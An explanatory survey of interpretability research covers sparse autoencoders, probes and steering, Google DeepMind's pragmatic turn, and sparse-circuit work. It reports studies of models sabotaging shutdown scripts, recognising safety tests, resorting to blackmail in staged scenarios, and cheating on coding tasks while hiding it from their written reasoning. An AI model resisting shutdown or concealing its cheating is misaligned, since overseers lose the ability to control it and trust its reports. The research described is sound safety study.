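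The task was to detect whether a user wants something harmful, whether or not the model complies. Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks. They also put some inside instructions that made them harmless, such as asking how many words the request contains. A detector that only reacts to alarming words would wrongly flag these harmless prompts.

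They then built a second test set with requests from other sources, new jailbreaks and new innocent wrappers. The requests included a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. As an example of the new wrappers, they might train a probe on prompts that ask for a word count and test it on prompts that ask for the text in capitals. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the second test set.

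Next, Smith and colleagues took activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B's chat version and compared an ordinary linear probe with probes limited to one SAE feature, or to between 2 and 50. The original Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on chat conversations, so the team also fine-tuned them on chats and tried training new ones from scratch.

The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used more SAE features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but, contrary to the team's prediction, transferred worse to the unfamiliar set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of the gap.

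Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which used all of its features. On familiar data, such a probe scored within 0.002 of one trained on the original activations, but on the unfamiliar set it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAE. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information the linear probe used to recognise harmful intent, and a better choice of features could not have recovered it.

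Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered the AxBench and probing studies, negative results on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the shortage of convincing successes anywhere. They decided to put less effort into basic SAE research and speculated that the whole field had over-invested in it, though they kept SAEs as one tool among others.

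The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in their test. They had used SAEs to clean the data after finding, through a feature for question marks, that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have relied on question marks and done worse on new data. They had also become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should outperform the probe, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and an SAE can represent a misleading pattern as neatly as the right one.

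### Did the tests treat SAEs fairly?

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected that the experiment started from a human concept. The model may use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful", and an SAE that captured it faithfully would do worse on a benchmark labelled by people. The commenter proposed testing how well SAEs predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, because this would not depend on human definitions.

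*SynthSAEBench* (February 2026) makes this explanation less convincing. It uses artificial activations built from known features, so there can be no mismatch between human and model concepts. The best SAE still reached an F1 score of only about 0.88, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Ordinary probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a real advantage because they had labels and the SAE did not, but the SAE still failed to cleanly recover features known to be present.

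The objection about steering is stronger. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench picked the wrong features. Some SAE features mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer rarely responded to the word "hair", but amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair. This explains why choosing features by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering in AxBench. The "primary" result also resembles Greenblatt's worry that amplifying the honesty direction may make the model continue as if it had already read a lie.

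Arad and colleagues find the useful features by amplifying each one on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words associated with it become more likely. This takes a single run of the model and no labelled data. On the 9-billion-parameter model in AxBench, keeping only features that passed the strictest check raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The score of 0.470 is higher than that of any other activation-based method at that layer.

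These gains come partly from how the comparison was made. Arad and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 before any filtering, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so something else in the set-up had already raised the scores. The filter also discards concepts whose features don't steer well, while the rival methods' scores are averages over all 500 concepts. Filtering therefore doesn't help a practitioner who needs to steer one of the discarded concepts.

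Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones, matching SAE features to tags such as "baseball" that Stack Exchange users had put on their posts. They also applied Arad and colleagues' check. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, though not to prompting. But they too kept only the best matches, and their method needs a large labelled dataset, which removes the main attraction of SAEs, that they work without labels.

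Other studies from 2026 mostly agree with the original ranking. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and discussed a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. The difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features, but the two settings used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. In August, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirmed across several methods and tasks that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best for steering. It also found that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, which suggests using a labelled probe to help choose among unlabelled features.

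### The winners' own record

Steering vectors beat SAEs on AxBench but scored far below prompting. Difference-in-means steering averaged about 0.24 on both models, while prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, so the gap was wider on the more capable model. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is true, but anyone who wants to control a model can also prompt it.

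Supporters of steering often add that it takes little computation. *On representation steering* (2025), a Stanford NLP post by AxBench's lead author, Zhengxuan Wu, argues that this matters little. He estimates that even a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1 per cent to the computation once the conversation reaches a few thousand tokens. Wu sees a better case for using steering to suppress a behaviour. Users can override an instruction with a jailbreak, but a newer method that trains a steering intervention on preferences resisted jailbreaks that defeated prompting.

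How well steering works also depends heavily on the concept, the layer and the input. On AxBench's larger model, the difference in means scored 0.322 at one layer and 0.158 at a later one. Counting ties as half a win, it beat the SAE on 58.7 per cent of concepts, so the SAE feature did at least as well on more than four in ten. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions. The right strength has to be found separately for each direction. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that, for SAE features, it can be only partly predicted from how crowded the neighbouring directions in the dictionary are. Zou and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiments had already shown that one fixed vector works much less well than a new one for each question.

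The near-perfect probe in the DeepMind experiment may not be typical either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of familiar concepts. In its simplest example, the training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes can fail on the missing pair, and so do SAEs, even with full supervision. A slower method, which runs a new search for the best sparse explanation of each activation, recovered the concepts. This is only a toy result so far, but it suggests that the problem may be the SAE's quick one-step encoder rather than the idea of sparse features.

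### Finding concepts nobody has named

In all of these tests, the researcher supplied the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is why SAEs did worse. Methods that use labelled data are well suited to detecting a known concept or steering towards it. SAEs, they argue, are better for discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline.

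Their main example comes from earlier work by Movva and colleagues, who train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, select the features that predict how many readers clicked, and have a language model describe what each feature responds to. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about surprise get more clicks. The researchers can then test the hypothesis by labeling the headlines for surprise directly. This test doesn't use the SAE, so an unreliable feature leads to a wasted check rather than a faulty detector. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

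This is good evidence because it includes rival methods, but it concerns headlines rather than the inside of a model. For discoveries about a model, Peng and colleagues cite Anthropic's attribution work. After writing a line that ended in "grab it", a model already had features active for "rabbit" and words that rhyme with "it", which suggested that it was planning the end of the next line. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for that, and intervention experiments supported the interpretation, but the work didn't include a comparison with another method of discovery. A plausible label isn't enough evidence by itself either. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing, got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks.

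Researchers can also make discoveries with simple methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to notice that machine-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at the text that activated it most strongly. The SAE's advantage in such cases is convenience, since its features often come with descriptions and it can separate several flaws that a probe would combine into one direction.

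The division between known and unknown concepts also leaves out a case that Sam Marks, who worked on circuits made of SAE features, considers more important than discovery. A researcher may know which concept is causing trouble but have no data that isolates it. His group had a classifier of biographies that relied on gender, and gender predicted the right answer in every example they had. They could still remove the gender features by hand. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. He still expects the problem to matter for safety, for instance in distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes.

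### Tools and programmes

Much of this criticism came from mechanistic researchers themselves. Neel Nanda was a senior author of the probing study and a co-author of the DeepMind post, and neither group stopped studying model internals. Both programmes also use linear probes and differences in means, so these methods belong to neither.

A steering score also does not show which tool explains a model better. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which editing a direction reliably changed a model's answer. The direction had two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no influence on the output, and one that could influence the output but was normally dormant. Editing them together changed the answer through a pathway the model did not otherwise use. The edit would count as a success on AxBench, but it was wrong as an account of how the model works.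 A mechanistic researcher could therefore lose to a top-down researcher on every steering test and still have the better explanation.

The results do damage the mechanistic ambition of making models safe by listing everything they represent. That requires a nearly complete dictionary, and the DeepMind team's SAEs lost some of the information that a simple probe used to recognise harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts. Marks agreed that people who had backed SAEs for this reason had "a big update to make". His own hopes had always depended on partial understanding being enough for some tasks, so the failure to list everything leaves them largely intact.

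## The case for pragmatic interpretability

The March 2025 decision concerned a single tool. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the same Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up a much larger aim, the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team's priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive safely. It now chooses problems that serve this goal and suit its skills, measures progress on tasks it can test today, and tries the simplest method first. It thinks the next researcher to join the field would usually do more good by working this way, but it doesn't want ambitious work to stop.

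### Why complete understanding looked out of reach

Some of the team's reasons come from its own work on SAEs. An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, and the team sees no sign that the error will disappear. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggests that the error contains things the model represents and isn't just interference. Researchers also couldn't say what a given amount of error meant. If a new design cuts the error from 20 to 15 per cent, they still don't know what new things it lets them do. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, admitted the next day that he had learned little from the first half of 2024, which the team spent improving such figures. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the work became productive once the team asked what SAEs were useful for.

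Superposition also remains a problem, especially where a model spreads a feature over several layers. Self-repair is another remaining problem, because it distorts experiments that disable a component. Zou and colleagues raised much the same problem in 2023 as an objection to circuits in principle, whereas Google DeepMind treats it only as a practical difficulty.

The systems have also become harder to explain. The indirect object circuit accounts for one token, but a current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, choosing each one partly at random, then call a program and continue from its output. An explanation of one step covers very little of this. The random choices also prevent researchers from using a standard technique to calculate how a small change early on would affect what comes later. Some researchers build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but the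 team sees no sign that this will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

The team thinks these difficulties arise because networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure, and the team is content to work with that, though it means giving up on a full inventory of what a model represents.

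More capable models also create research opportunities. Researchers had long predicted that models would notice when they were being tested, but observed only minor cases before 2025. Models now also cheat on tasks and sometimes act deceptively, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. Where a behaviour doesn't occur naturally, they can train a "model organism", a model deliberately given a known flaw.

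The argument depends partly on how soon AGI might arrive. Google DeepMind wants its research to produce results within about ten years, and it especially values work that would be useful within two to five years because it thinks AGI could arrive by then. Someone confident that AGI is decades away would feel less urgency. The team would want regular tests even on that view, because it thinks research progresses faster with feedback.

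### Proxy tasks

The team's central rule is to tie each project to a proxy task, something researchers can measure now that tracks a goal they can't yet test. The team calls that distant goal a North Star. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, one proxy task is to train a model to have a hidden goal and ask researchers who haven't been told the goal to find it. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress towards the North Star.

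Some projects begin with the task. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue without changing the training data. The cue appeared in every training example, much like the gender cue that Sam Marks's group faced. They tried several datasets and several unsuccessful methods before finding that they could remove, during training, the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

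Other researchers begin with curiosity and find a task later. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, trained to work through problems in writing, with the base model it was built from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. Most of the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it could backtrack fairly well too. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write, used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and used a steering vector to make the base model do so. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

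For work of this second kind, the team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a test. The test can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, but the result shouldn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. Google DeepMind considers it weak evidence if an SAE feature with a label about being tested affects a model, and better evidence if a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail in a staged scenario.

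Nanda distinguishes pragmatic interpretability from applied interpretability, where the goal itself is a present-day use, such as catching misuse of a product. In pragmatic interpretability, a proxy task matters only for what researchers can learn from it about the North Star, and they should replace it when it stops being informative.

### The shutdown investigation

The team's other main rule, method minimalism, is to try prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. The team's main example is a puzzle it solved in 2025 without using the model's internals. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a script about to shut them down. This would be alarming if the models did it to preserve themselves.

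Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilds the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model has to call a command repeatedly to receive maths problems, then submit all its answers once there are no more. On the third call it gets a problem and a warning that the next call will shut the machine down, so obeying means losing the chance to submit. The paper counts the model as compliant only if its next action is to make that call.

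The researchers started by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When the model disobeyed an instruction to allow a shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. It also often wrote that getting around the shutdown might be the real puzzle. So they changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
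|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The first figure makes resistance look more common than it was, because the strict measure counts harmless actions such as submitting early. But in the second condition the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. Some runs had also failed because the model treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown, so the third version told it to keep making the call. The same wording stopped the behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each.

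A perfect score over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, since a model that failed that often would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing every run. The wording of the instruction also matters a great deal. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that telling models to put allowing shutdown above "literally any other instruction" reduced resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and again finds that behaviour depends on the wording. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

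The team concluded that the test offers little evidence of a drive to survive, though it doesn't rule one out. The most useful result, in the last row of the table, is that Gemini never resisted after submitting its answers. A model that valued its own survival should resist then as well as before.

One commenter thought this missed the point. Safety researchers have long worried that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A model that reasons "if I am shut down, I can't finish these problems" is already thinking this way, whether or not it cares about survival for its own sake. Clear instructions may override the reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that reasoning about a single task is enough to explain the results, without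 a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter answered that one would expect the general tendency to appear when a more capable model applies the same reasoning to more situations.

The control experiment can't settle this dispute, because a model that resists only to finish its task would also comply once the task was done. The investigation makes a general survival drive less likely, but it does little to answer the commenter's worry. Google DeepMind itself says that models can cause accidents when they misread what their users want.

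### Are internals more rigorous?

Drawing a broader lesson from the case, Google DeepMind's researchers now think that rigour comes from testing hypotheses and combining several kinds of evidence. They used to believe that methods with access to a model's internals were inherently more rigorous than those that only observe its behaviour.

Nanda gave an example of how internals can mislead in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. David Bau's group had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave directions to the tower by way of Rome, which suggested that the researchers had replaced the old fact. But when someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit seems to have added a new association strong enough to override the old one and much else. Although the researchers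 had full access to the weights, it was asking the model a simple question that revealed what their edit had done.

Written reasoning can also mislead. Nanda described a study in which models sometimes gave contradictory answers about whether magnesium or aluminium has the higher atomic number, depending on the order of the two names. Their reasoning supported each answer and never mentioned the order. This is less of a problem in the shutdown case, because the written reasoning only suggested an explanation, and changing the prompts tested it. A comparable experiment on activations could have provided the same kind of evidence, but it would have taken more work.

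Researchers may not always be able to rely on reading a model's reasoning. According to Nanda, a team at OpenAI trained a model's reasoning to look innocent and found that the model still cheated on programming tasks but stopped mentioning it. If future models reason in vectors instead of words, there will be no reasoning to read, and a method that works on internals may be the simplest one left.

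### Exploring before choosing a task

Not everyone doing pragmatic work follows the team's procedure. Jack Lindsey leads a group of five at Anthropic that Google DeepMind praises highly. The post's opening example is the group's use of a simple steering vector to stop a model from recognising safety tests. The group starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and anything else until it understands it. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not much help along the way, and is wary of concentrating on them.

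A project led by Christina Lu began with the question of what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is inside the model. Her team worked for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the main direction of variation in its data seemed to track how far the model was acting as the Assistant. The team had something to test only after this, such as whether holding the model at the high end of that direction makes it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. The Google DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu's team had tried to choose a task at the start.

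Optimising for a task can also distort a result. When Lindsey's group steered a model away from thinking it was being tested, the model misbehaved more. If the researchers had chosen the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might have found one that caused misbehaviour directly, without changing whether the model thought it was being tested.

The Google DeepMind team attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. It doubts that most researchers can rely on either advantage. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because nobody has compared the two procedures among researchers with the same access.

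### Was this a move to top-down work?

The Google DeepMind team did not describe its change in those terms. It says that its new work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, that the programme is broader, and that the name doesn't matter much. An appendix classifies research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding.

| | To understand or explain a model | For other purposes |
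|---|---|---|
| Using internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Monitoring and steering |
| Using only behaviour | Reading the chain of thought, for example | Ordinary machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top left cell and now works in every cell except the bottom right. Much of representation engineering would fit in the top row, but the shutdown investigation would not. Neither Zou and colleagues' programme nor the circuits programme was built around studies like it.

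Daniel Tan had reached a similar view a year earlier in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024). He had spent six months on mechanistic research, including part of a training programme under Nanda, and had tried to connect SAE features into circuits and to find the circuits behind refusals in a small model. He found little in either case. He thought the indirect object circuit from 2022 was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model, and he called that "pretty damning". He also objected that researchers were studying single networks while developers were adding tools and other software around them.

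Tan proposed instead to build up an understanding of models from observation, without committing to a theory of how networks work. He compared this to inoculation, which doctors practised long before they had a theory of germs. One example he wanted to follow was research on the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A commenter pointed out that such research involves little study of model internals. Tan agreed, and said he really wanted an account of how a model's inputs lead to its outputs.

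Tan called both his approach and mechanistic interpretability "bottom-up methods to answering top-down questions". He seems to have meant that both build up from detailed evidence, whether or not it concerns neurons, to answer questions about things like goals and beliefs. In this sense the phrase would also cover much of the team's later work. When the December 2025 post appeared, Tan commented that it made the case in much more detail than he had.

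Nanda came closest to addressing the old distinction in his July interview, where he also said the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Wiblin raised the familiar objection that nobody understands a person by looking at individual neurons. Nanda answered that cells are tiny too, yet cancer treatments depend on knowing about them. But he conceded that the field had become fixated on one level, breaking models into neurons or SAE directions and hoping high-level answers would follow. He described SAEs as tools "from the bottom-up view" that researchers can use on high-level questions, and listed probes and talking to the model as alternatives. He said he had become less confident that anyone could tell in advance which level would work.

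Nanda's position is more modest than that of Zou and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that representations were the right level to study. He adopted their habit of starting from a high-level question, and often their tools, but he thinks the choice of level depends on what works.

Hendrycks nonetheless took the December post as vindication. In a comment that linked to his AI Frontiers essay, he thanked Nanda for changing course openly, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the delay on the field's deference to Chris Olah. The team now shared his doubts about complete reverse-engineering, but it still valued several mechanistic results that his essay had not credited, such as signs of planning inside a model.

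### Objections to task-driven research

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in a comment on the post that this way of choosing projects leads people away from important science. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. Ngo wants work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people predict whether a safety method will succeed. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at this, whereas pragmatic interpretability was closer to engineering and might drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians.

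Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that several incremental methods together could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can prove beforehand that they will. He added that what Ngo called engineering includes much of what most people call science. Their main remaining disagreement was about risk. Ngo felt confused about whether much engineering-style safety work helps or harms overall, while Shah accepted that any of it could backfire but expected it to reduce risk substantially on balance.

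Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it there should be. It still argues that researchers do too much of this work because they enjoy it. But it also admits that it can't easily tell how many people really work on ambitious reverse-engineering. This weakens the argument considerably, because advice about what the next researcher should work on depends on what others are already doing.

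Bau (2025) made a different defence of basic research in *In Defense of Curiosity*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop that month. He recounts that Venetian glassmakers had a practical business in spectacles, and that Galileo's improved telescope impressed the Senate because it could spot distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but he did, and he found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, since people can now take apart a second example of it. He considers it even more important to help people learn from AI so that they don't stop understanding the world. A proxy task for preventing disasters would not measure progress towards either aim.

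A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped the telescope would help settle the great scientific dispute of his time. Bau agreed and revised the passage. With that change, Galileo looks quite like the explorer the team recommends, who starts somewhere promising and looks for evidence that others can check. They differ in which questions they would consider important and how long they would wait for an answer.

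Others accept the approach but worry about the proxies. Once people optimise for a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they care about (Goodhart's law). The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss any model that lies more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could fail. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but considers this advice a good habit rather than a solution, because it doesn't tell researchers how to recognise that a proxy has stopped working before they have wasted months on it.

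A commenter on the December post gave the example of extracting a model's secrets by forcing its answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is" and letting it continue. This simple method works well now, but a more capable model may recognise the trick. Researchers who test it only on current models could therefore conclude that they don't need internals, when tests on future models would show the opposite. The commenter suggested training model organisms to recognise the trick and comparing methods on those. Nanda agreed that a model organism can test one specific prediction of this sort, but he prefers real models where they are a good proxy, because artificial ones may have quirks that don't carry over.

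The team's two rules are in tension. Method minimalism favours the simplest method that works today, while a North Star concerns models that may be able to defeat simple methods. The team proposes developing new methods once simple ones fail on a good proxy task, which works only if they fail there before they fail on real systems. Four days after the post, Leo Gao published a defence of ambitious interpretability, arguing that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding.

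The Google DeepMind team still builds mechanistic tools. It then announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of SAEs, on 22 December 2025. Its earlier position allowed for this, since it still rates SAEs highly for finding things nobody expected and welcomes shared tools that help others with proxy tasks. By the team's own standard, the new collection will have to be useful on those tasks, even if it reconstructs activations accurately.

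## The case for full understanding, and a proposal to automate it

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, days after Google DeepMind announced its change of course. He defines the goal of ambitious interpretability as fully understanding how neural networks work. He admits that this might be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying. In the comments, he said that this was his personal opinion and that OpenAI's interpretability team might not share it.

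### Gao's reasons

A model might pass every safety test because its training worked, or because it is scheming, behaving well until it has a chance to act on other aims. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish these explanations, but Gao thinks that understanding the mechanism could. He compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess from those, or can open a debugger and see at once how many assumptions were wrong.

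The shutdown investigation resembled the first method, and it would have been much harder with a model that hid its reasons. But the comparison is too favorable to the ambitious side, because a debugger displays variables that a programmer has already named, whereas finding and naming the variables in a neural network is most of the work.

Gao also wants knowledge that outlasts current models, since AGI will probably look very different from them. Researchers who know why a safety method works have some idea of which changes would break it. He compares working without that knowledge to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs again.

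Gao's remaining argument is about feedback. He agrees with Google DeepMind that it is essential, and says ambitious work has plenty. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can replace the feature's real activations with ones predicted from the explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that supposedly don't matter for ones from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and make them harder over time. Gao worries that few people will want to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

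These tests can show that an explanation fits a model, but not whether it is useful for safety. The Google DeepMind team made the same complaint about the falling error figures for its own SAEs. Gao would have to argue that the usefulness comes later, which he largely does in his essay.

### Models with very few connections

Much of Gao's optimism comes from his own group's research. Bricken and colleagues had tried and failed to give each neuron a single meaning by limiting how many could be active at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly limited the connections instead. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, it is harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

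They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuit's nodes are single neurons and single channels through which a component reads or writes, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The algorithm removes a node by fixing it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input.

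The clearest circuit closes strings in Python, where the closing quotation mark, single or double, must match the opening one. Near the start of the network, one neuron marks the position of the opening mark by being positive for either kind. A second neuron indicates the type by being positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where a positive value makes a double mark more likely. If the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0, the mark receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94 per cent, of the head's attention, so the head outputs nearly the mark's own value. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

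A second circuit, which decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, let the researchers predict mistakes. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. With made-up numbers, one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists, and the full model did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error, making the model predict two closing brackets when the list needed one. Mechanistic researchers had long promised predictions about untried inputs, and this is one of the better examples, though in a very small model.

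Gao contrasts these circuits with the 2022 circuit for indirect objects, which contained more than two dozen whole attention heads of 64 channels each and left out many of the network's other neurons. His group explains behaviours he considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But he concedes in a footnote that the two results are hard to compare, because his group built new models to be interpretable while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. He guesses that the method can be extended to existing models.

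In a fairer comparison, Gao and colleagues applied the same pruning to a sparse model and an ordinary dense one that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits easier to interpret but makes it worse at predicting text. Increasing the model's size eases this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. When Gao announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the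 method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

One possible answer is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A test on a different task worked less well. The researchers suggest building a sparse partner for only a narrow part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception.

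Even in the sparse models, the researchers started from tasks they had chosen and interpreted the three circuits that looked simplest. They think someone could find the string circuit without knowing the task, because its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283, and components the researchers left out of their account add another 1,217. They doubt anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing what it was for. So the method doesn't yet provide a way to find behaviour nobody had thought to look for, which bottom-up work was supposed to do.

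Jacob Drori replicated the main results, then presented evidence in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. This can happen because pruning searches for a small circuit that works when everything else is frozen, and that circuit may play a different role in the intact model. Gao and colleagues had warned that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test and that only some form of causal scrubbing would give full confidence.

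A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. That makes the sparse models easier to read, but it doesn't address Drori's objection, which is to the circuits rather than to individual weights.

### What a person could hold in mind

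In the longest challenge posted under Gao's essay, a commenter asked what "full understanding" would mean. The commenter thought it was unattainable if it meant that a person could answer any question about a model without handing it to another system, because a model contains more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in their head.

Giving the person plenty of time and letting them look up only the relevant parts doesn't help much. To be certain of an answer, they would still have to check the whole model for hidden structure that made the answer wrong. A defender could give up certainty and aim for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but now thought that self-repair and attention heads that work against the likely answer made it hard in practice. The commenter also asked why anyone would still call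 such a goal "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic".

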